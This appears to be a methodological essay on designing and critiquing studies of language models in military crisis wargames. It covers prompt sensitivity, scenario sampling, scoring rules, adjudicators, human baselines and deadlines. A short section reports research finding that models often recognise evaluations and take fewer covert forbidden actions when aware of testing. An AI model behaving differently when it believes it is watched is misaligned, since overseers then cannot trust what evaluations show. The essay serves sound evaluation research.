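A scenario can be described in many ways, but a model is given only one description of it. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) was an early attempt to measure how much the description matters. Five models advised the American president in a crisis over Taiwan, writing their own answers rather than choosing from a list. The researchers sampled 20 replies in each of 20 simulations and compared every pair of replies within a simulation. Their inconsistency score runs from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones. On average, replacing words with synonyms scores 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17, and changing the meaning 0.37, so they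 took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference in content.

At a temperature of 1.0, all five models gave replies that differed by much more than rephrasing alone would produce. The researchers then set the temperature to zero for four of the models and reworded the prompt in 20 ways without changing its meaning. Three of these models gave replies that differed about as much as they had for a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2, while GPT-4's differed less. In another test, the 20 prompts combined five crises, two roles for the model and two choices of country to advise. The replies varied about as much as they had at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.8, except for GPT-3.5's, which varied about as much as they had at 1.2.

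In the paper's detailed results, rewording a prompt caused significantly less inconsistency than sampling at the usual temperature of 1.0, and the larger variation came from prompts that changed the crisis, role or country. These results support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that equivalent prompts can cause more inconsistency than temperature does for most of the models. The inconsistency score measures only how different two replies are, so a switch from one peaceful plan to another may count as much as a switch from talks to an attack.

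Rewording can still shift an average substantially, as Elbaum and Panter's 50 added words did. Researchers can sample different wordings without running more games by writing ten versions of a text and playing each once, instead of playing one version ten times. The average then no longer depends on one choice of phrasing. If they are comparing two conditions, both should use the same ten versions.

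For a change of language, the translation itself is a possible explanation, especially as Touchent had Claude Opus 4.6 translate the prompts and three of the nine models tested were also Claude models. The test of reasoning language with an English prompt was one half of a two-by-two design that also included a Japanese prompt. For Claude Sonnet in the winning scenario, the launch rates were:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Japanese |
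|---|---|---|
| English prompt | 93% | 37% |
| Japanese prompt | 80% | 7% |

Translating the prompt while keeping the reasoning in English lowered the rate by only 13 points, which is not significant with 30 runs. Changing the language of the reasoning had a large effect with either prompt, lowering the rate by 73 points with the Japanese one, so a quirk of the translation is unlikely to be the main cause. Touchent also searched Sonnet's explanations for moral terms such as "civilians" and "genocide", which the prompt never used. They appeared in 80% of the Japanese explanations in this scenario and 43% of the English ones. Among the English runs, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 with moral terms and 11 of the 17 without. This fits the idea that Sonnet reasons differently in Japanese, but it writes its explanation and decision together, so the moral terms may not be what prevented a launch.

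To generalise about a language, a study should use several independent translations, for the same reason that it should use several wordings, and test the translations in many scenarios.

### What single questions miss

Benchmarks can include hundreds of scenarios because each scenario needs only one answer. Jensen and colleagues chose this format in 2025 partly because they considered crisis simulations too cumbersome for developers to repeat with every new model. Cost is a weaker objection to simulations now that the same team has collected 380,000 answers for one paper. At one request per choice, that many requests would be enough for nearly 12,000 two-player games of 16 turns, although the prompts in a long game are longer and more expensive.

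A single question also puts the model in a situation someone else chose, whereas in a game its own earlier moves help determine the situations it faces. Suppose model A would launch a nuclear weapon in half of all desperate situations, but plays so cautiously that it faces one in only 2% of its games. Model B would launch in only a tenth of desperate situations, but plays so recklessly that it faces one in 40% of its games. A looks five times as dangerous as B when asked about a desperate situation, but in complete games A launches in 1% and B in 4%.

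Touchent's experiment has this limitation by design. The state must arm its nuclear weapons one round before it can launch them, and the fixed history in every run already includes this step. The experiment doesn't test whether Claude Opus would have armed the weapons, so the launch rates do not predict how often a full game would end in a launch.

Fixed answer choices leave out moves that a game could allow. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of their nuclear questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation and 14 of 24 on arms control. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating if certain conditions were met. In a game, the other side could accept the conditions, reject them or cheat, and the model would have to respond.

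A study could combine the two formats by asking single questions about 60 scenarios, playing full games of 20 of them, and checking whether the scenarios with the most aggressive answers also produce the most violent games. If they do, the answers are a reasonable guide to how the model would play the other 40. If they don't, only the games can support a claim about how the model plays.

### Building a varied set

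Sixty versions of the freighter crisis with different ship names would be one scenario for most purposes. A better method is to list the ways in which crises differ and sample from the combinations:

| Dimension | Possible settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Trade, territory, survival of the state | 3 |
| Power balance | Player weaker, equal, stronger | 3 |
| Who started it | Player, opponent, unclear | 3 |
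| Region | Five parts of the world | 5 |
| Wording | News report, intelligence brief, diplomatic cable, plain summary | 4 |
| Language | English, Japanese, Turkish | 3 |

These settings have 1,620 combinations. A random draw of 60 could put most of the survival crises in one region, so it is better to balance the draw, with each kind of stakes appearing in 20 scenarios, each region in 12 and each wording in 15. The researchers can then estimate an overall average and see whether, for example, the model is more aggressive when its side is weaker. They should write down in advance which combinations make no sense. In the foreign-policy benchmark, for instance, only neighbouring states could have a border dispute, and only a state with a navy or access to the sea could take part in a blockade.

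It also matters that the factor under study appears in varied forms. If every deadline in a study comes from a court ruling, an apparent effect of deadlines may be an effect of courts. *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999) describes this as a threat to construct validity, which is whether an experiment varies what it is supposed to vary. To reduce this risk, some of the deadlines could come from an ultimatum, an election or the start of winter.

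New texts may be less varied than they look, especially if a language model writes them from one example. To check for near-copies, researchers can replace names and places with placeholders and measure how similar the texts are. Shrivastava and colleagues masked country names for the same reason when they compared replies about different countries. Two stories with the same plot but different vocabulary will get a low similarity score, so a person should also group the scenarios by plot. Suppose 60 scenarios are 12 plots with five versions each, and the model's rates for versions of the same plot have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 60 scenarios are worth about 20 independent ones.

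Researchers should hold back some scenarios until the design is finished. If they adjust their prompts and rules while watching the results, the design may work only on the scenarios they watched. If they instead set aside 20 of the 60 at random, finish the design on the other 40, and then run the 20 once, they get a fair test on new material. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* applies the same principle to replications, arguing that they should use a new and often larger set of materials.

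Publishing scenarios creates another problem, because later models may train on them. Jensen and colleagues withheld most of their foreign-policy scenarios for this reason but released all the nuclear ones. Withholding scenarios protects future tests but makes the work harder for other people to check. A study could publish most of its scenarios and the method for writing more, while keeping a random subset private.

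### Sampling without a list of crises

Scenarios cannot be drawn at random from all possible crises, because no list of them exists. It is therefore unclear what a "between-scenario variance" describes, or whether a formula for random samples applies to texts that two or three experts thought of. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, makes a similar criticism of psychology papers on choosing materials, which have implicitly assumed that any set is representative. It argues that researchers should worry less about representing a population and more about whether their materials produce an effect for the reason they propose.

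This is good advice for a causal claim. Ten scenarios that each isolate the deadline are better evidence than a hundred in which it comes mixed with bad news. But following the advice does not justify a claim about what models do "in crises", which refers to a wider set of scenarios even if no one has defined it. Treating the scenarios as fixed does not solve the problem, because it limits the conclusion to those particular texts.

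Researchers can define the population of scenarios themselves. For example, a random sample of the 1,620 combinations above supports conclusions about all of them, provided there is a rule for turning each combination into a text. Readers can then judge how well the grid represents the crises they care about. Researchers can also start from historical records. Jensen and colleagues based their nuclear scenarios partly on the kinds of crisis in two research databases, one covering international crises and the other militarised disputes, and removed details that would identify particular events. Their experts chose the cases by judgement, but a future study could draw them from the databases at random. Even then, the sample would represent only past crises, very few of which were between nuclear powers.

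Reporting a rate for each type of crisis makes the choice of population less important. Suppose a model opens fire in 70% of games when its side is weaker, 30% when the sides are equal and 10% when it is stronger. The simple average is 37%. A government that expects to be weaker in 10% of its crises, equal in 50% and stronger in 40% can weight the rates accordingly and get 26%.

The margin of error reflects only the kinds of variation present in the existing scenarios. Two of the paper's authors wrote all 151 scenarios in the nuclear benchmark, and they acknowledge that their national and institutional viewpoint may have shaped the selection. Scenarios by writers in Islamabad or Beijing might differ in ways that resampling the original 151 could not reveal. The calculated uncertainty is therefore best read as a minimum. The most direct way to find out how much it understates the true uncertainty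 is to have several independent teams write scenarios.

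## Which control conditions separate the model's behaviour from the game's influence?

Even with sixty varied scenarios, the results will be misleading if the rules of every game reward escalation. A model may order a missile strike because of its training, or because the briefing called for firmness, the menu offered few actions except attacks, the scoring rule favoured the more violent side, or the adjudicator had just invented a skirmish. The strike looks the same in the record in each case. To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one and hold the others constant.

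### A rule that pays for escalation

Under Payne's territory rule, if State Alpha chooses an action with value *a* and State Beta one with value *b*, Alpha's gain in territory that turn is roughly

*k*(*a* − *b*),

where *k* is a positive constant. Suppose Alpha lodges a formal protest (3) while Beta begins a ground advance (70). Alpha loses ground in proportion to the gap of 67, and keeps losing it every turn until it matches Beta or Beta relents.

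The first use of a nuclear weapon raises the value of a threat to destroy the enemy's cities from 350, which is less than a tactical strike's 450, to the full 850. Payne reasoned that threats should carry weight only once someone has shown a willingness to act, which is a respectable idea in deterrence theory. But the rule also rewards the step counted in the study's best-known figure, tactical nuclear use in 95% of games.

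The game does not reward peace and gives players no way to settle. It ends when one side leads by five points, when one side surrenders, when both launch all-out nuclear war on the same turn, or when the turns run out. If both players return to their start lines, play continues, and a side that began slightly behind then loses. Combat destroys forces on both sides, but those losses don't count towards victory. Payne compares the structure to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who cooperate both do better than two who don't. The territory rule lacks that feature, because whatever one side gains the other loses.

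In 658 choices, no model made a concession, although a player choosing at random would have made about 175. Payne suggests that training may leave models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that they see any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the game's rules, a concession loses ground unless the opponent concedes at least as much, and gains nothing in return. Payne also takes GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games as confirmation of offensive realism, a theory in which rivals exploit states that show restraint. But two programs choosing at random would support the theory just as well if one chose only from high steps and the other only from low ones.

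The players did not see the ladder's numbers, but they did see the territory balance, and near the end of one game GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on "the only victory metric". The game may account for much of the overall level of escalation, but the differences between models need another explanation, because all three played under the same victory rule. GPT-5.2's average action in open-ended games was 78, compared with 187 for Claude and 183 for Gemini.

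### Three other rules

Researchers could find out how much the rule matters by replaying the same scenarios under different ones.

| Version | What a higher action does | What the player sees |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Gains territory | Territory balance every turn |
| Settlement | Gains territory, but delays a settlement that counts as a win for both | Territory balance and the settlement rule |
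| Neutral | Nothing, because territory follows a path fixed in advance | Territory balance every turn |
| Hidden | Gains territory | No balance and no description of the rule |

Under the settlement rule, the game might end with a shared victory once both sides have stayed at or below their start lines for three turns. A model that still orders nuclear strikes is giving up an available win, which is much better evidence of a leaning towards force than escalation in a game that rewards it. Settling under this rule does not show that a model is peaceful. If the same model escalates when the rules reward escalation, researchers have mainly learned that it follows incentives.

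In a neutral version where territory never changes hands, the player has no incentive to escalate, but it also never loses ground, and either change could reduce escalation. A better version replays the territory changes from an earlier game played under the original rule, so the player sees the same losses but cannot affect them. Comparing this replay with the original game isolates the effect of the incentive, and comparing it with the fixed-territory version isolates the effect of losing ground. The replay works best in short games, because a player that launches a major offensive and then reads that it has lost a province may infer that something is wrong.

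The hidden version separates a player's response to the incentive from its response to the crisis. Existing data contain a rough form of this control, because on the first turn no player has seen territory shift. If the first moves are mild and the later ones severe, the players may have learned from the rule, but they may also be responding to each other's moves.

Real crises do sometimes reward the side that is willing to go further, as the original rule does. Payne's results are informative about how models play when escalation is rewarded, but they are much weaker evidence about whether models escalate in general.

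*Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) proposes that researchers show, before the first run, that an alternative to the behaviour being studied is reachable in the game. Otherwise, the set-up can steer a model into a behaviour that the researchers later describe as the model's choice. In a game like Payne's, running two scripted players that always return to their start lines would expose this problem in seconds.

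### What the briefing asks for

Payne's seven briefings all emphasise the consequences of losing or backing down. The first-strike briefing also tells both leaders that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Gemini's only deliberate all-out nuclear war came in this scenario, on turn 4, and its explanation that "the window for preemptive action is closing" repeats the briefing almost word for word. Some of the nuclear use in this scenario is therefore compliance with the briefing. The briefing did not dictate the result, however, since Claude doubted the intelligence in the same scenario and opened by returning to its start line.

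Smaller details of the prompt may matter too. Payne asked each model to justify its action against its forecast of the opponent's move. A model that went below the forecast had to explain why this was "strategically optimal", while one that matched or exceeded it had only to explain why it accepted the risk, so restraint was held to a higher standard. The leaders' profiles may also matter. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman" for its cultivated unpredictability, but the profile of Beta's leader already calls him unpredictable and describes his style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase Gemini quoted when explaining itself. Payne reports that the differences between models persisted whichever side they played, but swapping the two profiles between the states would test the profiles' influence more directly.

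Instructions that include avoiding escalation can still make models more aggressive. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had models simulate American crisis teams facing Chinese vessels near Taiwan, with and without a list of the president's priorities. The list put the lives of American service members first, the safety of the carrier group second and avoiding escalation third. With the list, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and GPT-4 chose to hold fire less often. A researcher who had seen only the version with the list might have attributed the added aggression to the models themselves.

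One useful control is a scenario without a conflict. The model gets the same role, rules and available actions, but the only issue to settle is a fishing quota that both sides are happy with. If the model still orders a blockade, conflict in the scenario cannot be the reason. The "neutral" scenario in Rivera and colleagues' study comes close, but it removes only the opening crisis and keeps the nations' clashing goals.

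Another control is a *placebo text*, which is as long as the sentence under study but irrelevant to the question. If the deadline version has two extra sentences about a court ruling, the control version could have two about the weather in the strait. This rules out an effect of length or distraction. Placebos are needed because even an apparently harmless sentence can change a model's behaviour, as when Touchent's redundant instruction to reason in English more than doubled Claude Sonnet's launch rate. For the same reason, researchers should use several different placebos and check that they give similar results. Elbaum and Panter's summary of escalation research, which hardly changed Mistral's score, worked as a rough placebo for their more effective prompts.

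Researchers also need proof that nothing else in the prompt changed. Mehmetcik logged a digital fingerprint of the briefing with every event in the game, so any accidental edit would show up.

### Menus and reference players

If a program always lists the options from mildest to most severe, a model that tends to pick later items will look warlike. Shuffling the list on every turn removes this bias. The shuffled order should come from a seed fixed in advance, so that it is the same in both conditions.

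Payne's menu has 8 steps below the status quo and 21 above it, 10 of them nuclear. This balance could also affect the results. To test this, researchers could run one version with 10 nuclear steps and another with 2, keeping the range the same. If the nuclear share of choices falls by about four-fifths, the models were spreading their choices across the menu much as a random player would. If the share hardly changes, they were choosing nuclear steps because of what those steps involve.

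Random players are the easiest control to run because they need no language model. They show what outcomes the rules produce by themselves. In Payne's game, for example, ten thousand plays between two random players would take almost no time and would show whether the aggressor's role has an advantage before any model plays it.

*Legal Is Not Good* (2026), a study of small language models in a new strategy game, checked for seat advantage in games between its reference players, which included a random player and several simple programs. The first seat won 51.5% of decided games, with an interval of 48.6% to 54.3%, so the seat made little difference. Four small language models that could choose only legal moves all did worse than random choice among those moves. Without the random baseline, a reader might have mistaken the models' consistently legal play for competence.

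The same study explains how a menu can create an apparent preference. Players could finish a turn only by choosing the option to end it, so each player chose that option about once per turn. If a player takes *a* other actions per turn, the option's share of its actions is 1/(*a* + 1), which is 20% for a player that takes four other actions and 50% for a player that takes one. This difference reflects the length of their turns rather than a preference for ending them.

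Simple rule-based players provide other benchmarks. One might always match the opponent's last move, and another might never go beyond a protest. If a model escalates no more than the matching program does in the same game, its violence may just be retaliation. League and Dawson also suggest comparing models with mathematically optimal play where it can be calculated.

### How much the adjudicator changes

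A simple test for what Matlin calls escalation through adjudication is to give the adjudicator 50 pairs of plans in which both sides only talk, and count how many of the resulting accounts include bloodshed. If 5 do, the rate is 10% per turn, and about 77% of 14-turn games would include bloodshed even if every player only talked (1 − 0.9¹⁴ ≈ 0.77).

Epstein measured how often rulings change when only the adjudicator changes. The test used 378 player actions from nine games of a scripted exercise about a security incident involving AI agents. For each action, the player states the odds of success, the adjudicator sets a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines whether the action succeeds. Epstein kept the actions and rolls the same and had different adjudicators rule on them again. In one case, a player claimed a 60% chance and rolled 10. Under the rulebook, the target was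 9 and the roll got a bonus of 2, so the action succeeded. Gemini 3.1 Pro, setting the target by its own judgement, chose 12 and gave no bonus, so the same action failed.

Adjudicators also gave different rulings when they judged the same actions twice. When Claude Opus 5 set targets freely, 15.9% of outcomes changed on the second ruling, compared with 2.9% when it had to start from the rulebook's number and adjust it. For Gemini, the figures were 13.5% and 6.1%. Each game had 42 actions, so a second run with Opus would change about seven outcomes per game under free rulings and about one when it started from the rulebook. Replacing Opus with Gemini added only about three percentage points to this noise, and nine games are too few to be sure that the increase is real.

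Most of these changes were not visible in the overall success rate. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, so total successes rose by only 8. Checking that two adjudicators grant success equally often is therefore not enough, because the reversals might include a naval attack that now succeeds and a peace mission that now fails. One of the exercise's four published findings rested on just 15 rulings, and every re-run changed how often that finding appeared.

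Keeping the actions fixed lets Epstein attribute each change to the adjudicator, but it leaves out how rulings affect later turns. In a live game, a failed peace mission on turn two alters everything that follows. Measuring those effects requires complete games with randomly assigned adjudicators. Studies that aren't about adjudication can avoid most of this problem by using fixed rules, or a model that may only adjust a figure from a rulebook. The adjudicator should also be blind to the experimental condition and to which model made the move. Rivera and colleagues used the same summariser for every model, which makes comparisons between players fairer but does not show how much the summaries raised or lowered escalation for all of them.

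### Does the model know it is a test?

People behave differently when they know they are being watched, and models may too. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts and prompts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a human baseline scored 0.92. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, found causal evidence that awareness of being tested makes models take fewer covert forbidden actions.

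Neither study used wargames, and the direction of the effect in a wargame is hard to predict. A model may hold back if it suspects a safety test, or launch missiles with little hesitation if it concludes that it is playing a board game. Disguising the game is also difficult, because real presidents don't choose from a menu of 30 options.

Researchers can compare three versions of the prompt, one that states the crisis is simulated, one that presents it as real, and one that says neither. Rivera and colleagues found no significant effect from stating that the crisis was simulated, but with ten games per version they could have missed a sizeable one. Telling a model that a crisis is real also doesn't guarantee that the model believes it. To check, researchers can give the transcript to a fresh copy of the model after the game and ask whether it looks like a test. If the copy says yes for all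 three versions, the prompts did not change whether the model believed the crisis was real.

Models may also recognise the events a game is based on. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, the model always invaded Russia, which looks more like reciting history than strategy. League and Dawson propose starting from the exact historical record and making increasingly large changes until the model stops following history. Mehmetcik instead replaced the real countries of the eastern Mediterranean with invented ones, so that models could not simply retrieve what they had read about the dispute.

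### Varying several things at once

League and Dawson describe three rival explanations for escalation in AI wargames. Payne attributes it to the models, while Panda and Reddie attribute it to training text full of coercion and deterrence theory. League and Dawson suspect that the game causes it, particularly through the goals it assigns.

Their suspicion comes from their border crisis between two states, Red and Blue, which turned nuclear only after they told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. It had not turned nuclear when they gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players had even dropped the nuclear demonstrations of the first version. Besides relying on a small number of runs, the comparison is weak because the instruction both gave Red a goal and made that goal a one-sided victory. A fourth version, in which Red's assigned goal is a settlement that both states can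 accept, would separate the effect of having any goal from the effect of seeking a one-sided victory.

League and Dawson's proposed experiment on goals and menus would be a *factorial design*, in which researchers run every combination of the settings. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Games with nuclear use | Own goals | Assigned goal |
|---|---|---|
| Free-form moves | 5% | 50% |
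| Menu | 20% | 95% |

Assigning a goal raises nuclear use by 45 percentage points with free-form moves and by 75 with a menu, an average of 60. The menu adds 15 points when players choose their own goals and 45 when goals are assigned, an average of 30. The difference between 75 and 45 is the interaction, meaning that each feature raises nuclear use more when the other is present. A researcher who tested goals only in free-form games would have found only the 45-point effect.

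Factorial designs also need fewer games than separate experiments, because every game counts towards both questions. With 300 games, or 75 per combination, each average effect is estimated by comparing 150 games with the other 150. At rates near 50%, this can detect a difference of about 16 percentage points. An interaction would have to be about 32 points to be detected with the same 300 games, so detecting an interaction of a given size takes four times as many games as detecting an average effect of that size.

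Interactions are fairly common. When Epstein broke down the variation in rulings, the adjudication method explained 0.2% of it, the choice of judge 1.0%, and the interaction between them 5.6%. All three effects are small, but reporting only the first two would have left out the largest.

Each feature with two settings doubles the number of combinations, so testing the goal, menu, scoring rule, adjudicator and simulation statement together takes 32. In a *fractional* design, researchers run a carefully chosen half of them. With 20 games for each of these 16 combinations, they can still estimate each feature's average effect by comparing 160 games with 160 others. However, they must assume that interactions among three or more features are negligible.

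Such an experiment could show that the game causes most of the escalation, but it could not distinguish Payne's explanation from Panda and Reddie's, because training text can only affect a game through the model. Researchers would need models with different training to tell the two explanations apart.

### What a changed sentence implies

Changing one sentence of a prompt and keeping every other word the same may not isolate that sentence's effect, because the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out, and the changed sentence can affect how it does so. Gui and Toubia (2023) identified this problem in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. In simulated experiments on how price affects demand, changing the price also changed unspecified details that should have stayed constant. In an experiment that randomly assigned prices to real shoppers, those details would be the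 same on average at every price.

A wargame briefing leaves much unstated. If Red is instructed to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the model playing Red may infer that diplomacy has already failed, that Blue is weak, or that the exercise's designer wants a war. It may also infer from a deadline that the crisis is at a late stage. Any of these inferences could be why the model escalates.

Researchers can spell out the details, such as that Blue's army is as strong as Red's, talks continue, and neither side has mobilised, but Gui and Toubia warn that details added for control become artificially prominent, and the model may give them more weight than it would in a natural briefing. They find it more promising to tell the model about the experimental design. For a wargame, the prompt could explain that a lottery decided whether Red would receive a goal, so the goal reveals nothing about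 Blue. Researchers can also measure the problem by giving each version of the briefing to fresh copies of the model and asking how strong Blue is and how likely it is to attack. If the answers differ between conditions, the sentence giving Red its goal also changed how the model assesses Blue.

Whatever the model inferred from the added sentence, it remains true that adding it made the model escalate, but the broader claim that having a goal makes the model escalate may not hold.

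### People as a comparison group

Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high "by historical standards", but historical leaders weren't playing this game. Human players under the same territory rule might also use nuclear weapons in nearly every game, especially because wargames give people a strong bias towards action, as League and Dawson note. Suppose the game raises every player's escalation score by *G*, and the players' own leanings add *M* for models and *H* for people. Models then score *G* + *M* and people score *G* + *H*. A study with only models measures *G* + *M*. To find out whether models escalate more than people, it also needs scores from human players, so that it can calculate *M* − *H*.

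Lamparth and colleagues are among the few who have measured both. In the version published in October 2024, 107 national security experts played in 21 teams. Each team advised the American president in a two-move crisis near Taiwan and could choose among 21 actions, from holding fire to an invasion. The researchers randomly varied the accuracy of a new AI weapon, the training of its crew and, on the second move, whether China sought to escalate or to keep the status quo. The models played ten simulated teams in each of the eight combinations, or 80 games per set-up. Whatever a team advised on the first move, the president then used the weapon and it killed Chinese militiamen by mistake. Every team therefore faced the same incident on the second move, which makes the comparison cleaner but leaves out how one decision leads to the next.

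China's posture affected the choices of people, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alike, and crew training affected none of them. The weapon's accuracy affected both models, while people showed only a tendency. On individual actions the agreement was patchier. A later version of the study doubled the number of experts and added GPT-4o:

| | Published version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 107 in 21 teams | 214 in 48 teams |
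| GPT-3.5 not significantly different from people | 13 of 21 actions | 16 of 21 |
| GPT-4 | 8 of 21 | 10 of 21 |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 9 of 21 |

Finding no significant difference between human and simulated teams does not show that they behave the same. For an action that about half the teams choose, comparing 21 human teams with 80 simulated ones can reliably detect only differences of about 34 percentage points or more. With 48 human teams, the threshold is about 26 points. The larger human sample should therefore have exposed more differences, yet the number of matches went up. Some of the original differences may have been specific to the first 21 teams. The GPT-3.5 results also changed in other ways, with crew training affecting the model's choices in the later version and accuracy having no effect.

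Only some of the remaining differences made the models more warlike than people. On the first move, the models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to let the AI weapon choose targets. In the published version, GPT-3.5 preferred to let the weapon fire automatically. On the second move there was no clear pattern. Payne's summary of this study, that models were "significantly more aggressive than human participants", is too simple.

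Lamparth and colleagues got much of the design right. People and models had the same briefing and menu of actions, the unit of analysis was a team's decision in both groups, and a random baseline showed that the two groups' resemblance was more than chance. They also gave the crisis no best action, so the rules did not favour either group. However, they asked the models to simulate a team of people accurately, which tests how well a model imitates experts, not what it would do if it were in charge. The imitation was clearly flawed, since the simulated discussions were implausibly harmonious and describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. In Hogan and Brennen's games, hawk and dove personas had a large effect, perhaps because they came with explicit instructions about war.

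A fair comparison also needs an adjudicator that doesn't know which players are human, and equal stakes, which are harder to arrange. Cohen points out that people arrive with grudges and favourites among the other players, and that they forget things. Researchers can't remove such differences, but they can record them.

Running people and models under both the original rule and a settlement rule would show whether the rule changes both groups' behaviour equally. Comparing them under the original rule alone would still be useful and would not need a very large sample. If models use nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games and people would do so in 75%, about 46 games per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The human games would need about 92 players, two per game.

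## How should deadlines, turn limits and failed runs be handled?

A rule that rewards escalation matters most when time is running out, because a player who is behind has few turns left to catch up. Time pressure from a deadline is easy to confuse with a turn limit or a failed request, since all three might be called a "timeout". A deadline is part of the story, and researchers may want to study its effect. For example, the players read that a court will award the strait after turn ten, and the award has consequences for them. A turn limit is part of the program, which stops the game after, say, 40 turns, whether or not the players know about it. The limit affects how much of each game researchers see. A request to a model can also time out because the supplier's server takes too long to answer, which leaves data missing.

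### Payne's evidence on deadlines

Payne ran nine games with no deadline in the scenario and twelve with one. In the deadline games, the briefing gave the date, and the program stopped play on that turn and gave victory to the side with more territory. The most severe step GPT-5.2 reached in a game had a median of 175 without a deadline (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) and 900 with one (halfway between a threat to destroy cities and a final nuclear warning). Undoing the two accidents that raised its moves to all-out war lowers the 900 to about 790, still far above 175. GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 with a deadline, while Claude's went from 187 to 198 and Gemini's from 183 to 180.

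No scenario appeared in both conditions, however, and the scenarios with deadlines also had graver stakes.

| Scenario | Deadline | What the briefing puts at stake | GPT-5.2's peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alliance test | None | Credibility with allies | 125–250 |
| Power transition (two versions) | None | Rank among the great powers | 175–450 |
| Resource race | 15 turns | The last accessible mineral deposits, winner takes all | 450–725 |
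| Standoff | 12 turns | A territory vital to national security | 850–950 |
| Regime survival | 20 turns | Overthrow of the government | 725–1000 |
| First strike | 15 turns | Annihilation by an imminent nuclear attack | 950–1000 |

The first-strike briefing calls for "decisive nuclear action", and the regime-survival briefing tells leaders to consider all options despite the nuclear taboo. The mix of opponents also differed, since Gemini and GPT-5.2 met once without a deadline and five times with one. The difference in stakes could be the whole explanation, but the mix of opponents is unlikely to be, because GPT-5.2's results also reversed when only its games against Claude are counted.

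Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time from that of the scenarios' content. But he argues that each model behaved consistently across scenarios, which suggests they were responding to time rather than to incidental features of the stories.

The table offers little support for this argument. The resource race and the first-strike crisis both have a 15-turn deadline, but GPT-5.2's peaks in the two do not overlap. The resource race has the most explicit deadline of the four, since whoever holds more territory on turn 15 wins everything, yet it produced the lowest peaks. GPT-5.2's consistent restraint without a deadline is also weak evidence, because two of those three scenarios are mirror images of each other and none threatens the state's survival. A model that responds strongly to existential stakes rather than deadlines would produce the same pattern.

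The briefing's call to strike first explains two of the three all-out nuclear wars better than the deadline does. Payne attributes all three to certain defeat or existential pressure "at an approaching deadline", but these two took place on turns 4 and 5 of the first-strike scenario, with at least ten turns to go.

In the other three scenarios, the timing supports Payne's explanation. In one regime-survival game, GPT-5.2 chose a conventional assault (80) on turn 18 and a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes (725) on turn 19 of 20. In a resource race, it ordered a tactical strike on turn 15 of 15, writing that "there is no future turn to recover". In a standoff, it threatened Claude's cities on turn 11 of 12. The briefing stayed the same throughout each game, so its wording alone cannot explain why the restraint ended when it did. However, GPT-5.2 was losing each time, so a growing territorial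 deficit could have contributed. Payne also chose these examples, so a fairer test would plot every action against the number of turns left in all eight of GPT-5.2's deadline games. His turn-by-turn records should allow this.

The paper also contains some evidence for a better comparison, between games with and without enforced deadlines. It quotes players on turn 18 of the 12-turn standoff and turn 40 of the 15-turn resource race, so some games must have continued past their deadlines. These cannot be among the 21 in the tournament. Payne adds that in early rounds of the first-strike scenario "without enforced deadlines", GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate even when told that survival required striking first. If the prompts were otherwise identical, this would be evidence against the stakes as the explanation. But the paper doesn't report how many such games there were or what their players were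 told about the deadline. A player on turn 5 cannot know whether the program will stop the game on turn 15, so if GPT-5.2 behaved differently that early, either the prompts differed or the difference arose by chance.

### Separating the deadline from the scenario

To settle the question, researchers would run every scenario with and without an announced deadline, keeping the stakes the same. In the alliance test, they could announce that the allies will choose sides after turn 12. In the resource race, they could keep the winner-takes-all award but say only that the ministry will make it at some point.

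The announcement and the enforcement should also vary separately:

| Version | What the briefing says | When the program stops |
|---|---|---|
| Announced and enforced | The award comes after turn 12 | After turn 12 |
| Announced only | The award comes after turn 12 | After turn 24 |
| Enforced only | The award will come, with no date | After turn 12 |
| Neither | The award will come, with no date | After turn 24 |

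Up to turn 12, players with the same briefing face the same situation whether or not the program will enforce the deadline. Researchers can therefore combine those turns from the enforced and unenforced games, which doubles the number of games for measuring the effect of the announcement. The "announced only" version shows whether escalation subsides once the date has passed. Its later turns need a separate analysis, because a player who sees the date pass without an award may stop believing the briefing.

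The deadline should vary between games, for example 8, 12 and 20 turns. If the deadline causes the escalation, the jump should move with it, to around turn 7 in the 8-turn version and turn 19 in the 20-turn version. If the jump comes around turn 5 regardless of the deadline, something else in the scenario is responsible. Using three deadlines turns the first three versions in the table into nine, and "neither" makes ten. Playing ten games of each version in seven scenarios would take 700 games for one pair of models.

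*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) reports a comparable experiment on job negotiations. Two copies of a model had 240, 300 or 360 seconds to agree on a contract, and each message used up the time it would take a person to say it. Each combination of time limit and prompt was tested in 100 negotiations. When the chat version of GPT-5.1 was told the limit only at the start, it reached a deal in 4% of negotiations. When every message also included the number of seconds left, the rate rose to 32%. The same model reached a deal at least 98% of the time when the limit was five to nine messages, so it was clearly able to negotiate.

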